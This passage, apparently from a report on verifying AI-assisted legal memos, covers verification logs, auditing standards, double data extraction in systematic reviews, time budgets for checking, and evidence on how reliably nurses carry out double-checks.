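| Reason | Page 2 is an allegation; page 31 records the payment |
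| Contrary evidence sought | Read all statement pages, 29 to 34; no later payment |
| File and tool | Hash of the working copy; tool version, prompt and full answer saved |
| Checker | K.M., 20 June 2025, 10:19 |
| Signatory | R.D., 23 June 2025; agrees, client confirms no later payment |

If the software records the times automatically and prevents later changes, this entry shows that K.M. gave an answer before seeing the tool's answer and that two people made these decisions about this version of the file. Another lawyer could repeat the check in a few minutes. But the entry doesn't show that K.M. read page 31 attentively or that no other page matters. If people type in the times themselves, the entry doesn't even show that they did the work in that order.

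Saving the tool's full answer is important because a model's performance can change while its version name stays the same. Williams notes that in sanctions proceedings, someone may have to reconstruct the input files, tool version and prompt. New York's court system keeps prompts from its judges and staff as records that auditors can examine. A law firm's log may reveal its strategy, so the firm should consider privilege before showing the log to outsiders.

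Auditors have worked under similar rules for decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires in *AS 1215* that their working papers show that they did the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when, and that the accounting records agree with the financial statements. The version in the Federal Register (2004) also requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. For a legal memo, the equivalent reader would be a lawyer from another team.

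Initials beside each step would not pass this test. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* explains that an initialled checklist can't be the only record that someone performed a procedure. But accountants Goldman, Landes and Mayes report that follow-up inspections commonly found auditors relying on spoken explanations instead of written records. Memory fades, which is one reason to complete records early. According to the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB cut the time auditors have to assemble their final file from 45 days to 14. A reviewer who fills in the log while page 31 is still open will have less to reconstruct from memory.

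### Double data extraction in systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a medical or scientific question and combines their results. Normally, at least two people extract the same data from each study, compare their answers and resolve the differences, as *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* explains. This takes a lot of time, but one person working alone makes many mistakes. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30%, whatever the person's experience. That figure counts even small discrepancies, so it doesn't measure how often the errors change a conclusion.

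Extraction from medical records is also error-prone. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* found published rates from 70 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. In a study with formal training and continuous quality control, the rate was between 104 and 257. The studies differed in other ways, so the controls may not explain all of the difference.

Hospitals can also repeat only part of the work. In *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns*, a second person at each hospital re-extracts the key data from a few randomly chosen records. The coordinating centre lists the differences, and staff meet to identify the errors and document a correction for each. A hospital that enrols 25 to 34 patients in six months rechecks three records. Three records are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but rechecking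 them could reveal that someone has misunderstood an instruction. A law firm could do the same with a few finished files every month.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on AI in this process. It compared human-only data extraction in six real reviews with extraction by Claude that a person then checked. The AI-assisted process was 91.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.5% of items, while the human-only process was 89.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.7%. The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But missing data was the most common error in both, so having a person check the AI's answers did not eliminate omissions.

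Running both processes and comparing them would use up much of the time saved. They disagreed on 22.8% of 9,341 items, or about 34 per study, so spending one minute on each disagreement would take 34 of the 41 minutes saved. Many of the disagreements may not matter. The error rates were 9% and 11%, so at most 20% of items could have an error in either process, and in some of the disagreements both answers must have counted as correct. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may miss less.

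### When checking costs more than doing the work

The time budget below is for a memo that makes 40 material claims about the debt file. All the times are assumptions. It allows two minutes per claim, more than the 46 seconds that people with the full article took in the CSIRO experiment, because a court file is longer and harder to read.

| Step | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Hashes, page numbers and a look at the text of 55 pages | 15 |
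| Question list | Adapted from an earlier case | 10 |
| Running the tool and reading the draft | One run | 15 |
| Independent answers | Four questions, eight minutes each | 32 |
| Checking claims | 40 claims, two minutes each | 80 |
| Keeping the log | 40 entries, 30 seconds each | 20 |
| Recheck and disagreements | Signatory's time | 20 |
| **Total** | | **192** |

If reading the file and writing the memo without AI takes four hours, including the signatory's review, the protocol saves 48 minutes. If a lawyer who knows this type of case can do it in three hours, the protocol takes 12 minutes longer.

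The steps that don't depend on the number of claims take 92 minutes. Each claim adds 2.5 minutes, including its log entry. For n claims, the protocol takes the same time as four hours of unaided work when:

92 + 2.5n = 240, so n = 59

A tool that expands the memo from 40 claims to 60 therefore eliminates the time saved. With 40 claims, the saving disappears once an average check takes longer than 3.2 minutes. The easiest way to reduce checking time is to delete claims the memo doesn't need, which the preparer can do before anyone checks them. Still, a protocol that leads the reviewer to page 31 may be worth an extra 12 minutes.

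Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which checking AI output often leaves little net benefit. Measured times suggest this depends on the task. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than by hand. The AI's part took 26.6 seconds, so a faster model would save almost no time. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, AI assistance cut the average time from 34.5 to 27.5 minutes, but the difference could have been due to chance.

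The time AI saves also depends on how thorough the existing review is. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case, while the research assistants who applied the full guidelines took 14.1. For 30,000 requests a year, that is 2,000 hours at the attorneys' pace and 7,050 at the research assistants'. If the research assistants saved 26% of their time, as the students did with the AI tool, a full review would still take about 5,200 hours, more than two and a half times as long as the current one.

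### Hard cases

A lawyer with only an hour before the deadline can't complete the full protocol. The lawyer should answer the four key questions from the file, which takes about 32 minutes, and use the remaining time on a short document that contains only checked claims. If the filing can't be that short, the lawyer needs to ask the court for more time. Skimming all 40 claims would be the worst response. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) wanted regulation requiring human checks, because people under time pressure might otherwise accept AI output at face value.

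A sole practitioner has to be preparer, checker and signatory. That makes it even more important to write down an answer before running the tool, and rechecking the memo the next day may help. Running the AI twice could expose some errors. Slides from the EPPI Centre, a London research centre, report that two extractions by the same AI agreed on 93.4% of items and that, with one exception, the errors affected different items each time. But the AI was working from well-written reports of drug trials. In the debt file, both runs would probably retrieve page 2 and repeat the mistake.

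Cost is another difficulty for lawyers without a firm. Cheong and colleagues interviewed one lawyer who couldn't afford Westlaw and had only the free database the Washington State Bar provides. If a lawyer in that position can't confirm that a case is still good law, the log should record the claim as unsure until the lawyer gets access to a citator, perhaps at a law library.

Comparing every page image with its text in a 50,000-page file would take 139 hours at ten seconds a page. The preparer can instead check a random sample of pages, along with every page where the software found little text. Reviewers can use sampling to estimate how many relevant documents the tool missed, but they still have to compare every material claim in the final memo with its source.

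Large files often contain many copies of the same document. Another lawyer described a case with more than 100,000 records and many duplicates. Exact copies have the same hash, so someone needs to read only one of them. But a second scan of the same letter will have a different hash, and two nearly identical statements may differ in a handwritten note that matters.

Recordings need a similar approach. Some public defenders search AI transcripts for keywords and then listen to the original recording at that point. This catches words the software added by mistake, but not words it failed to transcribe. Someone has to listen to the whole recording of a decisive conversation.

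If a source is in a foreign language, the original text is still the evidence, so reviewers have to check the translation as well as the claim. A German bank statement, for instance, may give both a *Buchungstag*, the date the bank recorded a transaction, and a *Wertstellung*, the date from which the transaction counts for interest. A careless translation might call both "date". For high-consequence claims, someone who reads the language should check the passage and its headings, and the log should name that person. A tool's good results in English don't replace this check. Williams warns that error rates measured in one language or jurisdiction generally don't carry over to another.

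Some documents must not go into the tool. Two of the public defenders said that prosecutors hand over sensitive material, such as unredacted bank records, only if the defence agrees not to give it to AI systems. That rules out even automatic transcription. The intake index should state which documents the tool may receive. If a question depends on a document the tool may not receive, a person has to answer it.

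### Do people follow such protocols?

There is little direct evidence from law. The lawyer in *Withers* who broke the firm's verification policy had to attend training courses on AI, but in a survey that Williams cites, nearly half of the respondents from law firms reported no AI policy, and most had received no training. All 17 people Cheong and colleagues interviewed considered human verification important, but 59% had not used AI for professional work, and nobody observed whether the others checked as carefully as they said.

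Hospitals provide better evidence, because many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance in observational studies ranged from roughly 50% to almost 100%. Nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms, had no colleague available, or believed the risk was low. Lawyers with a filing deadline have several of the same reasons to skip checks.

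People can comply with a checking rule and still check poorly. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses in children's wards. The nurses nearly always performed the required second check, but rarely independently. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and these checks reduced errors no more than a single nurse's check did. These checks took an average of 6.4 minutes per medicine.

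Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) adds that errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. Those nurses may have been more careful or had more time.

Staff can also leave out most of a check. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven parts of the double-check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the part checked most often.

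*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation, found that independent double-checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. The double-checks also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

These findings support law firms using a few independent checks rather than requiring a second signature on everything. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining what counts as independent, requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations, and providing enough staff. In the debt file, an experienced lawyer should independently check the date of the last payment, while one person can check the creditor's postal address. Hiding the tool's answer until the checker has recorded their own would prevent the non-independent second checks that were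 so common among the nurses.

A firm can test its own compliance by having someone repeat 20 randomly chosen checks from the original pages. Acceptance rates are less informative, because a high rate can result from either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The times in the log are more useful. A reviewer who accepted 40 claims in six minutes spent an average of nine seconds on each, about a third of the time Irons and colleagues measured for people who had only an AI explanation to read.
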